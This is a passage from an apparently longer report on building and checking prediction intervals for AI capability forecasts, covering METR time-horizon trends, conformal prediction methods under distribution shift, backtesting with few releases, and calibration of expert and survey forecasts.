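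In January, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for METR's horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, and Cotra went higher to allow for a faster recent pace. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the forecast looked much too low. But in November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public systems on METR's new tasks, close to Cotra's median. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months is barely more than one doubling, which doesn't fit a doubling time of 3.6 months. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high, or the old and new tasks put systems on different scales, or both. Whether the forecast succeeded depends on which set of tasks it was about.

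Readers can easily take an interval for a slope to be a prediction interval, as Ho and colleagues' forecast for October 2028 shows. They found that the best systems' capability had grown by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They extended this trend by three years to a capability of about 4.4 units, which they converted to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

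Nearly all of the published range's width comes from uncertainty about the slope. Over three years, slopes of 0.45 and 0.67 lead to capabilities 0.66 units apart. The conversion formula turns this difference into a factor of 11.4, and the published range spans a factor of 11.5. The range therefore barely accounts for the distance between an individual system and the trend line, or for errors in converting capability to hours.

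It also does not allow for a change in the growth rate. The rates before and after the break of April 2024, 0.352 and 0.689, both lie outside the interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That interval describes the average rate over the two periods, and more data from those periods would narrow it without making it a better guide to 2028. Three years at 0.689 instead of 0.55 would add 0.42 units, which multiplies the forecast horizon by 4.7, to about 80 weeks.

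Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive and list reasons progress could slow down or speed up, including slower growth in computing power and AI systems that speed up AI research. They also tested what the method would have predicted in September 2024, when reasoning systems were just arriving, because they considered that date the worst case. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. Such a small error in the worst case is mildly reassuring about forecasts one year ahead, but it can't show how large the error becomes after three years.

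### Saturation and the edge of the measuring scale

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow even if capability keeps rising. Pimpale and colleagues allowed for this by using an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% for SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI found flawed tests in 16% of the tasks, and a system that failed those tasks and passed all the others would score 84%, below the forecast of 87%.

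Early scores reveal little about whether a benchmark's ceiling is below 100%. Suppose four successive systems would score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark without flaws. If 16% of the tasks are impossible, they score 42%, 61%, 74% and 80% instead. A forecaster who fits an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% to the first two scores predicts 78% and 88% for the third and fourth systems. Those forecasts are too high by 4 and then 8 points, so the error grows even though the systems improved at a constant rate.

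An acceleration in capability makes forecasts too low, while an unexpected ceiling makes them too high. The two effects can cancel out for a while, so a forecaster may have small past errors without understanding either effect. Near the ceiling, intervals are also often too wide because they are based on past errors from the middle of the scale, where scores change quickly. For a system that is almost certain to score 97 or 98%, the forecaster can cut off any part of the interval above 100% without losing coverage, but the lower end stays too low.

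METR's time horizon has no ceiling of this kind, because the fitted curve can cross 50% success at a length beyond the longest task in the suite, but the estimate then becomes less precise. On version 1.1 of the suite, METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes, a span of 1.7 doublings. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings.

This increase in measurement noise alone can break the coverage guarantee, because forecast errors for earlier systems contain less noise than the error for the next system will. Suppose forecasts of true ability have an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and measurement noise grows from the level in the first of those intervals to the level in the second. If all errors are independent and normally distributed, a 90% band calibrated on the earlier noise covers about 70% of later results, even if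 the pace of progress and the forecaster's skill stay the same. The actual loss of coverage is probably smaller, because all systems face the same tasks and so share some of the noise.

Errors in human times can also bias horizon estimates. The human times for the longest tasks in the suite are probably too high on average, because an unusually high estimate is more likely to put a task among the longest. METR calculated in March that correcting for errors in human times might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though it couldn't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. The correction made little difference for systems before Opus 4.5, so a calibration set of those systems would contain almost none of this bias.

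Adding longer tasks makes horizon estimates more precise, but it also changes the quantity being forecast. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31. The new suite also lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so a slightly different trend. The November update added still longer tasks and some open-ended ones, so forecasters' past errors are again on a different scale from the result they are forecasting.

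### The doubling time's resistance to changes of method

Estimates of the doubling time have been far more stable than estimates of the horizons themselves, as ErnestScribbler found when varying the human task times. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months under steady exponential growth (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). This is similar to METR's figure at the time, even though the 80% horizons it estimates are far lower than METR's.

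The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in the scale between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the recent pace of progress. It could have made progress look too fast while the best systems were crossing it, but the best horizon was already about an hour in March 2025, and nearly all the growth since then has been beyond that stretch.

These checks are good evidence that METR's tasks record a real acceleration. They don't address the main problem for a prediction interval, because they all reanalyse existing results. Changing the treatment of human times moves the doubling time by less than 10%, while starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts it by more than half. Which start date to use depends on which past period the next year will resemble, and refining the curve can't settle that.

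Estimates of the recent pace are also less stable than estimates of the long-run pace because they rest on few systems. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year and 185 for 2024. Five months later, METR estimated the doubling time for the whole period since 2024 at 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. Someone forecasting a year ahead would have expected 2.7 doublings using the 135-day estimate and 4.1 using the 89-day estimate, a difference larger than the invented band of 1.2 doublings.

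Discarding all forecast errors from before a break leaves too few for a 90% interval, which needs at least nine. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months apart. At that rate, one developer takes almost two years to release nine systems, but only 18 months separate the April 2024 break that Ho and colleagues found from the October 2025 break that METR suspects. Pooling errors from several developers would yield nine sooner, but this works only if all the developers changed pace together. METR's evidence for the second break comes from Anthropic alone, and Google has reported no significant acceleration of its own research.

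## Methods that adjust for change, and tests of whether they work

A forecaster who doesn't want to discard old errors can give them less weight. Barber and colleagues proposed a way to do this alongside their bound for non-exchangeable data. The forecaster picks a decay factor $\rho$ below 1 and gives the latest error a weight of $\rho$, the one before it $\rho^2$, and so on, while the unseen next case gets a weight of 1. The forecaster then sorts the past errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights until the sum reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the unseen case's. The error at that point becomes the half-width of the interval.

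With 20 past releases and $\rho = 0.9$, the past weights are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and sum to 7.9. The unseen case has a weight of 1, which is 11% of the total. The past errors make up only 89%, so the running total never reaches 90% and the interval is infinite. More cases wouldn't help, because the past weights always sum to less than 9, which keeps their share below 90%.

A slower decay gives a finite interval but hardly discounts the past. With $\rho = 0.95$, the unseen case has 7.6% of the weight, so the interval can leave out past errors with a combined weight of at most 2.4%. Even the oldest of the 20 errors has 2.7%, so the interval always extends to the largest error, however old it is. With equal weights, it would extend only to the second largest. With $\rho = 0.99$, which Barber and colleagues used in their experiments, the interval leaves out the largest error only if it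 is among the ten oldest. In both cases, the interval is at least as wide as with equal weights.

The weighted interval keeps its full coverage guarantee if the cases are exchangeable, and otherwise the total-variation bound limits the loss of coverage. For 20 independent cases whose distribution moves by at most 0.01 in total variation distance from one release to the next, the loss is at most 20 percentage points under equal weights and 16 with $\rho = 0.95$. For a sudden break $k$ releases ago, the loss is at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho = 0.95$, this limit falls below 5 percentage points 59 releases after the break.

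Recency weights do much better in long series. Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 observations with two sudden changes, and also used 3,444 observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states. The target was 90%:

| Method | Sudden changes: coverage | Width | Electricity: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.5% | 5.99 | 85.2% | 0.565 |
| Recency weights on the errors | 88.4% | 6.83 | 89.0% | 0.606 |
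| Recency weights on the errors and the fit | 90.6% | 4.13 | 89.3% | 0.527 |

Weighting the errors widened the intervals, which restored most of the coverage. Refitting the forecast with more weight on recent data then made the intervals narrower than the original ones. For AI forecasts too, correcting an outdated growth rate is likely to help more than adjusting the intervals around a forecast that still uses it.

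Stocker and colleagues tested several weighting schemes on simulated data whose average jumped immediately after the last of 300 calibration cases. Coverage was about 84% with equal weights and 81% when only the last 50 errors counted, but close to 90% with weights that declined gradually. The last result is hard to explain, because all 300 errors came from before the jump and no weighting of them could have revealed it.

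### Weighting past cases by resemblance

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight past cases by how much they resemble the next one. Let $x$ be the facts known about a case before its outcome, such as an AI system's training compute. The weight $w(x)$ is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable those facts are for the next case than they were for past ones. With $n$ past cases, the unseen case's share of the weight is

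$$\frac{w(x_{n+1})}{w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_n)+w(x_{n+1})} .$$

The rest of the procedure is the same as with recency weights. The interval has its full nominal coverage if the cases are independent, the forecaster knows the ratio, and the relationship between facts and outcomes hasn't changed.

Suppose 20% of past systems were large and 80% were small, but the next one will be large with probability 80%. Each large system gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each small one gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With four large and 16 small past systems, the past weights add up to 20. If the next system is large, its weight is 4 out of a total of 24, or 17%. Because this is more than 10%, the 90% interval is infinite. A finite interval would require at least 36 past systems in the same proportions.

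Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by drawing test cases with certain characteristics more often, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell to 82.2%, and the correct weights raised it to 90.8%. But the researchers knew the correct weights because they had designed the shift.

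Someone forecasting AI capability has to estimate the ratio, but has no data to estimate it from for a system outside the observed range. If the next system will use more compute than every past system, the record contains no comparable cases to give more weight. The relationship between compute and capability may also change, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute.

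### Adaptive conformal inference

The weighting methods require some idea of how the next case will differ from past ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the interval after each result. They replace the fixed miscoverage level $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$, build the interval at that level, and then update it:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t) .$$

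Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it contained the target, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045, which makes the next interval wider or leaves it unchanged. A hit raises the level by 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss.

Whatever the data do, the average miss rate over $T$ forecasts satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T} .$$

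Adding up the updates shows that the left-hand side equals $|\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}|/(\gamma T)$. When the working level is below 0, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so the level rises. When it is above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.

The guarantee requires neither exchangeability nor stationarity, but it is uninformative for short records. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and 20 forecasts, the bound on the gap between the actual and target miss rates is 0.95, so even missing every time would be consistent with it. Reducing the bound to 0.05 takes 380 forecasts, or 3,620 with the step size $\gamma = 0.005$ that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments.

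Even after 380 forecasts, the bound applies to average coverage over the whole record, not to the probability that the next interval will contain its target. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could achieve a 10% miss rate by giving an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes coverage averaged over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

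Gibbs and Candès also prove, under simplifying assumptions about how conditions change, that after the method has run for a long time, the miss probability for individual forecasts stays near $\alpha$ if the ideal working level changes slowly. But even if that level moves by only 0.001 per forecast on average and the step size is the best possible, the bound allows a typical gap of about 21 percentage points between the miss probability and $\alpha$.

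With few calibration cases, the method can also produce only a few different widths. In the earlier example with 19 invented errors, if $\gamma = 0.05$, the first interval uses the 18th smallest error, 1.2 doublings. After one miss, the level falls to 0.055 and the interval uses the largest error, 1.5 doublings. After a second miss in a row, the level falls to 0.01. A finite interval at that level requires at least 99 calibration cases, so the interval is infinite. If the calibration set stays the same, eight intervals in a row are infinite before the level returns to 0.05. Adding new errors to the calibration set would shorten this period.

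Much longer records give better results. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 shares, calibrating each interval on the previous 1,250 trading days. Coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing. This held even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the fixed-level method failed. They also predicted the 2020 election results of about 3,000 American counties in order of time zone. The fixed-level method's coverage dropped sharply when the counts moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%. In both tests, the adaptive method could adjust using hundreds of results that came in after conditions changed.

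### Control-based methods

Conformal PID control adjusts the half-width $q_t$ directly, so the interval doesn't have to use one of the past errors. Its simplest form is

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta(\text{err}_t - \alpha) ,$$

where $\eta$ is again a step size. With $\eta = 0.5$ doublings and a 90% target, a miss widens the band by 0.45 doublings on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.05. Suppose the band starts at 1.2 doublings and a break raises every error to 2.5. The half-width goes to 1.65, 2.1 and 2.55, so the fourth forecast after the break is a hit. The interval stays finite throughout, but it still misses three times first.

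PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, terms from engineering. The update above is the proportional part. The integral part responds to the accumulated excess of misses, and the derivative part adds a forecast of the next error, which can help with regular patterns such as seasons. Researchers are still developing these controllers, as in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026).

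Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, extend the method to forecasts made $h$ steps ahead. If no error ever exceeds $B$, the average miss rate of the simple update over $N$ scored forecasts differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{B+\eta h}{\eta N} .$$

With $B = 3$ doublings, $\eta = 0.5$ and 20 scored forecasts, the bound is 0.35 for forecasts one step ahead and 0.5 for forecasts four steps ahead. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 140 forecasts at one step ahead and 200 at four. These figures are better than those for adaptive conformal inference, but they assume a cap on the size of the errors, which in AI forecasting would have to come from judgement.

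The bound gets worse for longer-range forecasts because feedback arrives late. After a structural break, someone who forecasts a year ahead every quarter will publish several more intervals based on the old errors before the first miss widens later ones. After 20 such forecasts, the last four are still unresolved, so only 16 errors are available.

Wang and Hyndman calibrate separately for each number of steps ahead, since errors usually grow as forecasts look further ahead. They also use the overlap between long-range errors. Their own method, AcMCP, replaces the derivative part with a prediction based on past errors at the same number of steps ahead and on the errors expected at fewer steps. They doubt that forecasting the errors separately helps when the underlying statistical model is already good, because it often just adds noise.

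One test used 5,000 simulated observations from a stationary series, with forecasts up to three steps ahead and 500 cases each for fitting and calibration. PID control and AcMCP kept coverage close to 90% in every stretch of 500 forecasts, and AcMCP's intervals were narrower. Coverage fluctuated much more with the other methods, including intervals from a statistical model of the correct form.

Steady coverage of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because a controller can produce it without making the probability for the next forecast any more accurate. If each interval independently had a 90% chance of containing the outcome, coverage over stretches of 500 forecasts would still vary, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. A controller reduces that variation by widening the interval after misses and narrowing it after hits.

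Each of these intervals also covers only one date. If a forecaster wants a 90% probability that the intervals contain the results of all four quarters of a year, they can divide the 10% miss allowance equally among the quarters and use a 97.5% interval for each. Each quarter's interval then needs at least 39 calibration cases.

### Intervals that follow the size of recent errors

Adaptive intervals respond only to whether a forecast missed. Qu and colleagues also use how large the last error was and in which direction. For time series, they fit this statistical model to the errors $e_t$ of the combined forecast:

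$$e_{t+1} = \delta + \varphi e_t + \sigma_t z_{t+1}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = c + a e_t^2 + b\sigma_{t-1}^2 .$$

The first equation is autoregressive, so part of each error carries over to the next. The second, known as a GARCH model, makes the expected size $\sigma_t$ of the next shock larger after a large error. The forecaster estimates the five parameters on the fitting set, uses them to turn the calibration errors into standardised shocks $z$, and finds the usual $k$-th smallest absolute shock, $d$. The interval for the next case is

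$$\hat{y}_{t+1} + \delta + \varphi e_t \pm d\,\sigma_t .$$

Suppose $\delta = 0$, $\varphi = 0.5$, $c = 0.05$, $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.5$, $d = 1.7$ and the previous variance was 0.2. If the last forecast was 1 doubling too low, the centre moves up by 0.5 doublings and the band extends 1.1 doublings either side of it. If the last forecast was only 0.1 doublings too low, the centre hardly moves and the band extends 0.7 doublings either side.

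The large-sample guarantee for stationary series still applies if the standardised shocks are stationary and the parameter estimates converge. In Qu and colleagues' time-series simulations, the adaptive intervals had about the same coverage as the ordinary ones and were only modestly wider. But those simulations used noise with constant variance, so they didn't test the method on the changing variance it is designed for. In the equity-premium data, the two kinds of interval had almost the same coverage and average width.

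With 20 releases, a forecaster would estimate five parameters, plus any weights, from ten errors. The other ten errors are enough for a finite 90% interval, but the interval would always use the largest standardised shock among them. The model also assumes that large errors eventually die down, but a lasting change in the pace of AI progress keeps producing them until someone corrects the forecast.

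A forecaster can adjust for changing variance without fitting so many parameters. When Gibbs and Candès predicted share volatility, they divided each error by the predicted volatility, and coverage was much steadier than with undivided errors. For METR's time horizons, a forecaster could divide each error by the measurement noise expected at the predicted task length, using METR's published confidence intervals as a guide. The band would then widen as AI systems approached the longest tasks in the suite. The forecaster has to fix the divisor before the new result comes out.

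### A benchmark of eight methods

In January 2026, Sabashvili compared eight ways of setting prediction intervals on more than 3,000 series of monthly sales in entertainment, fashion, restaurants and electronics from several countries. Every method used forecasts up to 12 months ahead from AutoARIMA, which chooses a standard time-series model automatically. The target coverage was 90%, and Sabashvili left all settings at their defaults.

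| Method | How it sets the interval | Reached 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| MSCP | Recent errors, separately for each number of months ahead | Yes |
| Parametric | Bell-curve formula from the fitted statistical model | Yes |
| ACI | Adaptive conformal inference | Yes |
| AcMCP | Wang and Hyndman's controller | Yes |
| Global-CP | Errors on other series, for the whole 12-month path | Yes |
| Nixtla-CP | Errors from several past windows, using a software package | No |
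| EnbPI | Errors of statistical models fitted to resampled data | No |
| SPCI | Prediction of the next error's range from recent errors | No, and furthest below |

Sabashvili then ranked the methods by the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside. An interval 2.4 doublings wide scores 2.4 if it contains the result and 8.4 if the result falls 0.3 doublings outside it. MSCP, the parametric formula and ACI did best. With more series, MSCP came first, the parametric formula second and ACI third.

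The simplest conformal method beat the more elaborate ones, and a textbook formula beat adaptive conformal inference. This is useful evidence about ordinary business data, where next year mostly resembles the last few. But the scores are averages over thousands of series, so they don't show how a method performs after a sudden break in a single series. Better settings might also have changed the ranking. EnbPI reached 90% coverage in Stocker and colleagues' simulations but not on the sales data, so its performance depends on the kind of series and the forecaster.

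### Backtests and how little 20 forecasts can show

The usual check is a rolling-origin backtest. The forecaster goes back to an early date, makes a forecast and an interval using only what was known then, and compares them with the next result. They then move forward one release and repeat. For AI forecasts, this requires the scores as originally published. METR has corrected past horizons, and each new fit of the Epoch Capabilities Index changes old values, so today's tables contain information that forecasters didn't have at the time.

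Calibration uses up much of a short record. With 20 releases and a rule that needs no fitting, the first finite 90% interval requires nine earlier errors, which leaves 11 releases for testing. If actual coverage were only 75%, there would still be at most one miss in those 11 tests about 20% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster tests a claim of 90% coverage on 20 independent forecasts and rejects it if there are five or more misses. If the claim is true, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution and the chance of a false alarm is 4%. The test detects the problem only 59% of the time if actual coverage is 75%, and 17% of the time if it is 85%. With 40 forecasts and a threshold of eight misses, the false-alarm rate is still 4%, but the chance of detecting 75% coverage rises to 82%.

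Clustered misses make the test less reliable. In the earlier example of dependent errors, 49.5% of misses were followed by another miss, although overall coverage was 90%. If the chance of a miss depends only on whether the previous forecast missed, five or more misses in 20 forecasts occur about 12% of the time, three times the stated false-alarm rate.

### Conformal test martingales

A backtest with a fixed threshold is valid only if the forecaster decides in advance when to count the misses. Someone who checks after every release and stops at the first bad total will raise too many false alarms. Barber and colleagues point to Vladimir Vovk's sequential tests of exchangeability, which avoid this problem. The tests use a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game.

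One simple version bets that errors are growing. If the errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the $t$-th error is the largest so far with probability $1/t$, whatever the earlier ranks were. A fair bet on that event therefore pays $t$ times the stake. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a quarter of the current capital on each release. A win multiplies the capital by $0.75 + 0.25t$ and a loss multiplies it by 0.75. The expected factor is

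$$0.75 + \frac{1}{t}\times 0.25\,t = 1 ,$$

so the game is fair. A version of Markov's inequality for fair games limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 to 5%, however often the forecaster looks. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the errors aren't exchangeable.

Suppose betting starts with the tenth release and the first six bets lose, reducing the capital to 0.18. If a break then makes each error larger than all previous ones, the next three bets multiply the capital by 4.75, 5 and 5.25, raising it to 22. The test raises the alarm after three unusually large errors, by which time a 90% band may have missed three times.

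If the capital stays low, the errors may be exchangeable, or they may have changed in a way the bets weren't designed to detect. This version would miss a change that made forecasts consistently too high without making the errors larger. The forecaster can bet on several kinds of change by dividing the starting capital among them, but each bet then takes longer to reach the threshold. None of these tests can detect a change before it affects a result.

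### What to state alongside a band

Since 20 results can't establish a band's coverage, a reader needs to know how the forecaster built it. The invented 90% band of 14 to 74 hours might come with these details:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | METR's first published 50% time horizon for the named developer's next major AI system, on the current task suite |
| Calibration cases | 19 forecasts made before their results came out, with errors measured in doublings; a list of the AI systems, their developers and any cases left out |
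| How far ahead | One release, expected within three months |
| Assumption | The next error is exchangeable with the 19 past ones, so the pace of progress and METR's measurement noise haven't changed |
| Record | Every band published so far, with the date, direction and size of each miss |

A forecaster who used weights or an adaptive method should report the decay factor or step size and when they chose it. An adaptive band also needs a different label, because its 90% is a target for average coverage over the long run, not the probability that the band will contain the next result. The record of hits and misses has to start with the first band published, because a forecaster could otherwise erase each miss by changing the method and restarting the count.

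## Expert forecasts and estimates of risk

The spread of expert opinion measures disagreement, so it leaves out any error that the experts share. Write expert $m$'s forecast of an outcome $y$ as

$$f_m = y + b + e_m ,$$

where $b$ is an error that all the experts share and $e_m$ is expert $m$'s own. Adding the same $b$ to every forecast moves them all together, so the spread depends only on the individual errors. Suppose the experts forecast a time horizon, their own errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and they all underestimate growth by 1.5 doublings. The middle 90% of their answers then extends 0.8 doublings either side of the average, and the outcome lies well outside. Surveying more experts doesn't help, because it measures the spread more precisely without revealing $b$.

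The spread can also be far too wide. If $b$ is zero and 100 experts make independent errors, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.05 doublings, a tenth of the spread.

An expert's own range expresses uncertainty about the outcome. In this spring's survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039 and a 75% chance that it will happen by 2065. The range from 2039 to 2065 has a nominal coverage of 50%, but its actual coverage is unknown and could be estimated only from a record of similar ranges.

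### Calibrating experts on resolved questions

To calibrate an expert, a forecaster collects numerical questions that have resolved (whose outcomes are known) and compares the answers with the outcomes. The questions come in different units, so the errors have to be put on a common scale. One way is to divide each error by the half-width $s_i$ of the range that the expert gave:

$$R_i = \frac{|y_i - f_i|}{s_i} .$$

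If $q$ is the usual $k$-th smallest of these scores, the next interval is $f \pm q\,s$, which is wider than the expert's range when $q$ is above 1 and narrower when it is below 1. Suppose an expert forecasts a time horizon of 24 hours with a 90% range from 12 to 48, one doubling either way. The calibrated interval runs from 7 to 84 hours if $q$ is 1.8, and from 15 to 39 hours if $q$ is 0.7.

Surveys often publish only medians, and the errors then need another common scale. The AI Digest survey for 2025 is the most convenient example. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of its 421 participants with the results. In the table below, the size of each miss is a ratio of odds for percentages and a ratio of values for the other two questions:

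| Question | Median forecast | Result | Size of miss | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 times | Too low |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 1.03 times | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7 times | Too high |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 times | Too low |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 times | Too low |
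| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | 2.8 times | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2 times | Too high |

Seven errors are too few for a 90% interval. A 75% interval uses the sixth smallest error, a factor of 2.8 in the odds. If the median forecast for another benchmark were 60%, the interval would run from 35% to 81%, which is wide but probably reflects the uncertainty better than the spread of a few experts' answers.

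The calculation treats a question about opinion polls as comparable to one about a benchmark, which is hard to defend. All seven questions also cover the same year, so one surprise could have affected several of them. In late December 2024, when the survey was still open but some participants had already answered, OpenAI announced o3 results that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

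### Why short-term questions resolve first

Calibration on resolved questions assumes that they resemble the unresolved ones. They differ in at least one way, because questions about the near future resolve first. A 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity asked experts and superforecasters 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of them now have answers and that the next group will resolve in 2030. An earlier set of 111 questions on AI, commissioned in 2019, had horizons of six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

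Forecast errors usually grow the further ahead experts look, but one-year forecasts don't show how fast. If yearly surprises are independent and of the same typical size, the typical error 14 years ahead is $\sqrt{14}$ (about 3.7) times the one-year error. If the experts have the pace of progress wrong by a constant amount, the error is 14 times as large as after one year. A forecaster who wants to turn errors from 2026 into an interval for 2040 has to choose one of these assumptions, or something between them, without data to guide the choice.

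The wording of a question can also bias the record. If a survey asks what year AI will reach a milestone and the milestone arrives earlier than forecast, the question resolves and the forecast counts as too slow, but if the milestone is late, the question stays open and nobody records a miss. Questions about the best score by the end of a year have the same problem, because a forecast can prove too low in March but can't prove too high until December. Scoring such questions before the deadline will therefore turn up too many underestimates. Scoring all the questions with the same deadline together, after it has passed, avoids this bias.

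The choice of questions also affects what can be inferred from forecast errors. In January, Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. They included tasks that AI systems would probably be able to do by the end of the year, such as solving the hardest problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and tasks that they probably wouldn't. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that the milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. Cotra didn't automatically raise the probabilities of more extreme events in response. One reason was that the tasks had been chosen partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI systems.

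### Which errors were one-sided

The broad expert panels have mostly underestimated AI capability. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the probabilities of different results on three benchmarks and of an AI system winning Olympiad gold by July 2025. Domain experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. But the same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so the direction of past errors in one field is a poor guide to their direction in another. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

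The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI has a shorter record because it began in June 2025 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute reports that GPT-5.2 soon scored 33% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, above the panel's median forecast of 14% for 2026. The median expert had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. A reader commented below the report that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The measurement was noisy, but under the resolution rules the final figure will be at least 33%.

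*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from this panel and elsewhere with events up to October. Most panellists had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who is on the panel, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September.

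There is good evidence that the panel was too cautious. Many of these questions close in December, so an October count was bound to include more underestimates than overestimates. But the early count can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, and it doesn't affect the question about work tasks, which had already reached its deadline.

Todd also checked personal intervals against the results, which few forecasters do. Three of the five intervals contained the result, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If the intervals had 90% coverage and the questions were independent, two or more misses in five would happen about 8% of the time, so this record alone doesn't prove overconfidence.

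Other forecasters have made the opposite error, overestimating progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025 but was too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath. Revenue forecasts, however, were almost all too low. Cotra predicted $17 billion for 2025, which was close to the survey's median but only a little over half the result. Even *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

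If past forecasts were all too low, a forecaster can use the signed errors to move the next interval up. This works only if the experts keep making the same mistake. Todd had been forecasting something between the older, slower trend and the faster one since 2024, and reports having corrected this by the end of 2025. Adding the old error to the corrected forecast would count the correction twice. This problem can be avoided with a statistical model by keeping it fixed while its errors accumulate, but experts revise their forecasts as they learn more.

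AI Digest's 2026 survey closed on 25 January, and its forecasts cannot be scored until the year ends. Forecasts of the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index have already moved. Cotra's median in January was 169. In April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a prediction market that copies the survey's question, put the chance of 170 or more at about 73%. If Epoch AI changes what the scores mean, the market's rules let the person who settles it adjust them or declare the result ambiguous, so a calibration record would then include that person's judgement.

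### Intervals produced by AI systems

AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions, so their intervals are much easier to test than those of experts. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 systems for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about business, politics, sport and other subjects. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the systems' training data ended. The systems could search a fixed collection of older news articles.

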